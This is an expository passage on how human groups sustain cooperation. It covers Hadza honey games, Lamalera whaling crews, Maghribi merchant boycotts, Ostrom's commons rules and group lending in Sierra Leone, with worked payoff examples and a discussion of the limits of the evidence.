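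For *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers* (2012), Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues visited 17 camps and had 205 adults play a public goods game with sticks of honey. Each person received four sticks to keep or contribute to a pot, which the researchers tripled and shared among the camp's players. People also named those they would like to live with next and chose who in the camp should receive gifts of honey.

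Contributions differed more between camps, and less within them, than they would have if people were assigned to camps at random. People also tended to name others who had contributed about as much as they had. This assortment may arise because generous people choose to live together, or because people become more generous when they live in a generous camp.

One visit could not separate these explanations, so Kristopher Smith, Coren Apicella and colleagues repeated the game over several years. Their 2018 paper, *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation Despite High Levels of Residential Change and Mixing*, covers 383 people in 56 camps, including 137 people who played in two or more years. Some camps contributed more than others in every year, but a person's past contributions did little to predict their later ones. Pairs who had contributed similar amounts were not noticeably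 more likely to live together afterwards. The best predictor of a person's contribution was what their current campmates gave.

These results favour local norms or reciprocity as an explanation over people sorting themselves into camps by fixed type. They do not quite establish that campmates influence each other, because a good week of hunting may make a whole camp more generous. People may also choose campmates for reasons that a honey game does not measure. *Approach to Resource Management and Physical Strength Predict Differences in Helping* notes that Hadza prefer to live with relatives, especially the wife's.

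Partner choice could still matter without lasting sorting. If stingy people expect their campmates to move away, they may share to keep them, and everyone will then look equally generous. Like punishment, partner choice may be hard to observe when the threat of it is enough to make people share.

Frequent movement can also weaken the relationships that make people return favours. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) found more reciprocal sharing among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, in camps whose membership changed less. In unstable camps, people got food from others more often by taking it than by returning favours. The study was observational, so people may also have stayed longer in camps where sharing already worked well.

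### Whaling crews in Lamalera

Hunting a large animal can pose a different problem, because nobody gets anything unless enough people turn up. In the village of Lamalera in Indonesia, crews harpoon sperm whales from open wooden boats. In *Rousseau's Whale Hunt?*, Alvard and Nolin (2002) asked whether a man's choice between joining a whaling crew and fishing from a small boat was a real case of Rousseau's story about the stag and the hare. They found that whaling brought in more food per person on average than fishing, though many trips caught nothing.

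If those averages describe a hunter's real choice, a man who expects the others to come has no reason to stay away, so turning up, at least, is a coordination problem. Fixed rules for dividing the catch make it easier to solve. Crew members, boat owners and craftsmen such as the sailmaker each receive particular parts of the animal, so nobody needs to bargain on the beach or worry about being cheated of his share.

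A whaling crew can also tolerate some absences, unlike a group in a weakest-link game. Suppose a boat needs eight men and each man turns up 75% of the time. If the crew has exactly eight members, a man who goes down to the beach has a 13% chance that all seven others will come. If it has twelve, the chance that at least seven of the other eleven will come is about 89%. With the payoffs of Skyrms's stag hunt, where hunting is worthwhile above 75%, four spare members turn a foolish gamble into a sensible one. (The calculation ignores the smaller share each man gets when more come.)

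Lamalera's crews formed partly through lineage rather than through free partner choice alone. In *Kinship, lineage, and an evolutionary perspective on cooperative hunting groups in Indonesia* (2003), Alvard found that membership of a lineage, a group descended through the male line, explained who sailed together better than genetic relatedness did. Descent through one line places everyone in a clear group, whereas cousins may disagree about which relatives count. The villagers could therefore form dependable crews without choosing each member on merit.

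The study shows that the payoffs and customs fit a coordination problem, but it does not show that the customs caused the hunt to succeed, because nobody compared similar villages with and without them. Average catches also don't show what a particular man would have earned on a day when his boat stayed ashore. A stag hunt with two choices leaves out the possibility that a man, once at sea, might still be tempted to row less hard than the others.

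### Merchants who refused to hire cheats

Long-distance traders cannot prevent free-riding by watching each other. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants now known as the Maghribi traders did business around the Mediterranean through agents in distant ports. An agent could sell a cargo, report a lower price and keep the difference. Many of the merchants' letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Cairo.

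In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economist Avner Greif argued from these letters that the traders controlled their agents by sharing information and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated any of them. Around 1055, for example, merchants heard that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had compensated the victim.

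Greif's theory also explains why a merchant whom the agent had never cheated would join the boycott. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10 and each year has a 90% chance of still being in business the next. If he stays honest, he can always find work, but if he steals, he will never work again. A wage of 1 per year is then enough to keep him honest, because he can expect to earn 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total from honest work.

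If a merchant breaks the boycott and hires a known cheat, there is a one-in-five chance each year that the merchant will no longer need him, and nobody else will hire him. The cheat's chance of still having the job next year is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. To keep him honest, the merchant must pay him at least (1 − 0.72) × 10 = 2.8, nearly three times what an agent with a good record would cost.

Merchants thus save money by refusing to hire the cheat, so the boycott does not suffer from second-order free-riding. This argument holds only if other merchants also refuse, news of cheating travels, and there are enough honest agents to hire instead.

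Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, dispute this reading of the letters. They argue that the Maghribi traders used courts and legal documents much as other medieval merchants did, and also did business with outsiders. In their view, the letters show that the traders worried about reputation, as merchants everywhere do, but not that they formed a closed coalition that boycotted cheats collectively. Greif replied in the same journal that most of the legal cases they cite did not involve overseas agents, and that courts played only a marginal part in controlling such agents.

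The evidence can't fully separate the two accounts. Letters can show that particular merchants stopped dealing with an agent, and court documents can show that someone sued. Neither shows why other agents never cheated, since the threat of a boycott or a lawsuit may deter people even if no one carries it out. Boycotts and courts may also have worked together. A court can establish whether an accusation is true before merchants act on it, and an agent who fears a boycott has a reason to settle a case even in a port where no judge can reach him.

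Greif's theory shows that a boycott could sustain itself without courts. It is uncertain whether boycotts among the Maghribi traders did so, because nobody knows how many letters were lost or how many boycotts and court cases the surviving ones represent.

### Canals and fishing grounds

A farmer whose field lies on an irrigation canal can't refuse to share the canal with a neighbour who steals water. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied many communities with this kind of problem in *Governing the Commons* (1990), including irrigators in Spain and the Philippines and fishers in Turkey. The communities whose arrangements had lasted usually had clear rules about who could use the resource. Members helped make the rules, and they or monitors accountable to them watched for violations. Offenders faced *graduated sanctions*, which started small and increased for more serious or repeated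 offences.

Clear membership rules also exclude people, but mainly outsiders. Ostrom contrasts the lasting arrangements with fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, also in Turkey, where nobody limited the number of boats and competition for the fish became uncontrolled. Keeping outsiders out can protect what members save by limiting their own use, while sanctions deal with members who take too much.

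In the fishery at Alanya, the rules meant that monitoring took almost no effort. Around 100 fishers listed all the good places for nets and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved one place east every day until January and one place west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. A fisher who took someone else's place would meet its rightful user there in the morning. That user had reason to object, and others would support him to protect their own turns. Taking turns at a canal has a similar effect, since the next farmer in line is already waiting for the current turn to end.

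The small size of the fines is harder to explain. Suppose taking water out of turn is worth 100 to a farmer, the fine is 20 and there is a 50% chance of getting caught. The farmer expects to gain 100 and lose 10, and only a fine above 200 would deter someone who cared only about money. Ostrom's explanation is that most members are willing to follow the rules as long as others do. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that offenders get caught. A large fine for someone who took water once to save a dying crop might only cause resentment. Those who keep offending can face harsher penalties.

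Communities can also pay people to catch rule-breakers. In some Japanese villages, guards could keep the cash and sake they demanded from anyone they caught breaking the rules of the common land. Villages in the Italian Alps gave part of the fine to whoever reported the offender. Casari and Plott (2003) tested a version of the Italian system in which a player could pay to inspect someone and collected a fine only if that person had taken too much. This system raised group earnings. Paying punishers backfired in Alam and Rai's experiment, but punishers there could collect a bonus for fining innocent people.

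Ostrom's cases show that communities can govern a shared resource without private ownership or state control. They are weaker evidence about which rule makes a community succeed. She chose cases because they were informative, and the successful ones tended to have several of the rules at once. Villagers who already trust each other may also find it easy to keep fines low. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found that they mostly supported her list, but these studies were also largely comparisons of existing communities.

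Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, ran a cooperation experiment with members of 49 groups of herders and farmers who managed forest together in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and their members spent more time on patrol. These members gave up measurable time to enforce a rule, which is closer to what Guala asked for. However, the study compares existing groups, and it measures the time spent guarding the forest but not the private gains that might offset it.

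### Groups that borrow together

Rules and sanctions also have to keep working after people get used to them. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 loan groups (7,108 borrowers) in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The groups usually had five members and repaid a shared loan in monthly instalments. If a group did not repay in full, every member lost access to future credit.

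Suppose each of five members owes 20 a month. If one pays nothing, the other four must pay 25 each to keep the group's credit. They may prefer that to losing future loans, and the fifth member can take advantage of this. But if two stop paying, the remaining three must pay more than 33 each, and they may decide that the next loan isn't worth it.

Borrowers formed their own groups, but not with their closest relatives. Once they had the loan, they couldn't escape responsibility for a member's share by dropping that person, so they relied on embarrassment, social pressure and ostracism. The lender's form of exclusion was harsher. It refused new loans to every member of a group that repaid badly, even those who had paid their share.

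Sabin and colleagues measured how much of each instalment a group paid within 30 days and how promptly it made any payment. Both measures started high, declined over the life of the loan, and recovered when the group began a new one. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, for groups that went on to another loan.

| | Amount paid | Promptness |
|---|---|---|
| From month to month within a loan | −0.64 | −0.97 |
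| From the end of one loan to the start of the next | +4.24 | +2.87 |

In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described people who became "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Hardly anyone paid nothing throughout a loan, but 91% of the groups in the interview sample had at least one member who had paid less than their share at some point. In 63%, someone had missed payments and later resumed. Other members often covered the shortfall, mostly out of loyalty or duty.

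Before each new loan, staff reminded borrowers of their responsibility for each other. Sabin and colleagues attribute the recovery to this fresh start and the decline to fading motivation. They argue against the usual alternative explanations. Borrowers who had learned that cooperating didn't benefit them would not have started cooperating again with the same people. Selfish borrowers who planned to defect would have stopped paying in the last months of a loan, but payments often rose then. Hardship doesn't seem to explain the decline either, since groups rarely used the savings they had set aside for it.

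The evidence against a shortage of money as the explanation is less complete. A new loan brings cash as well as a reminder, and the first instalment is easiest to pay while some of that cash is left. Measuring promptness reduces this problem, because even a tiny payment counts as prompt, but having cash makes prompt payment easier too. An experiment could settle this by reminding randomly chosen groups of their duties halfway through a loan, without giving them any money.

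Sabin and colleagues also report that payments fell faster with each successive loan. They estimate that, in the 197 groups that received five loans, the amount paid rose by about 0.9 percentage points per month during the first loan and fell by about 2.2 points per month during the fifth. Selection probably exaggerates this change, because a group had to repay its first four loans well to receive a fifth but was counted however badly it repaid the fifth. Among all groups, the monthly decline grew less, from about 1.7 points to 2.9.

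The decline is well established, at least in these groups, but its cause is less certain. The study did not vary members' power to punish or to choose their partners, so it can't show whether either would have prevented the decline. It does show that groups can find it hard to keep everyone paying even when they choose their own members, know one another well and face a severe shared penalty.

Close friendships may make enforcement harder. Sabin and Reed-Tsochas, in *Able but Unwilling to Enforce*, combined data on 5,487 group loan repayments in Sierra Leone with ethnographic research. Closer ties among members improved repayment only up to a point, after which people became too reluctant to punish their friends. Groups split into separate circles did worse on average. Their members were more willing to punish people from the other circle but had little influence over them.
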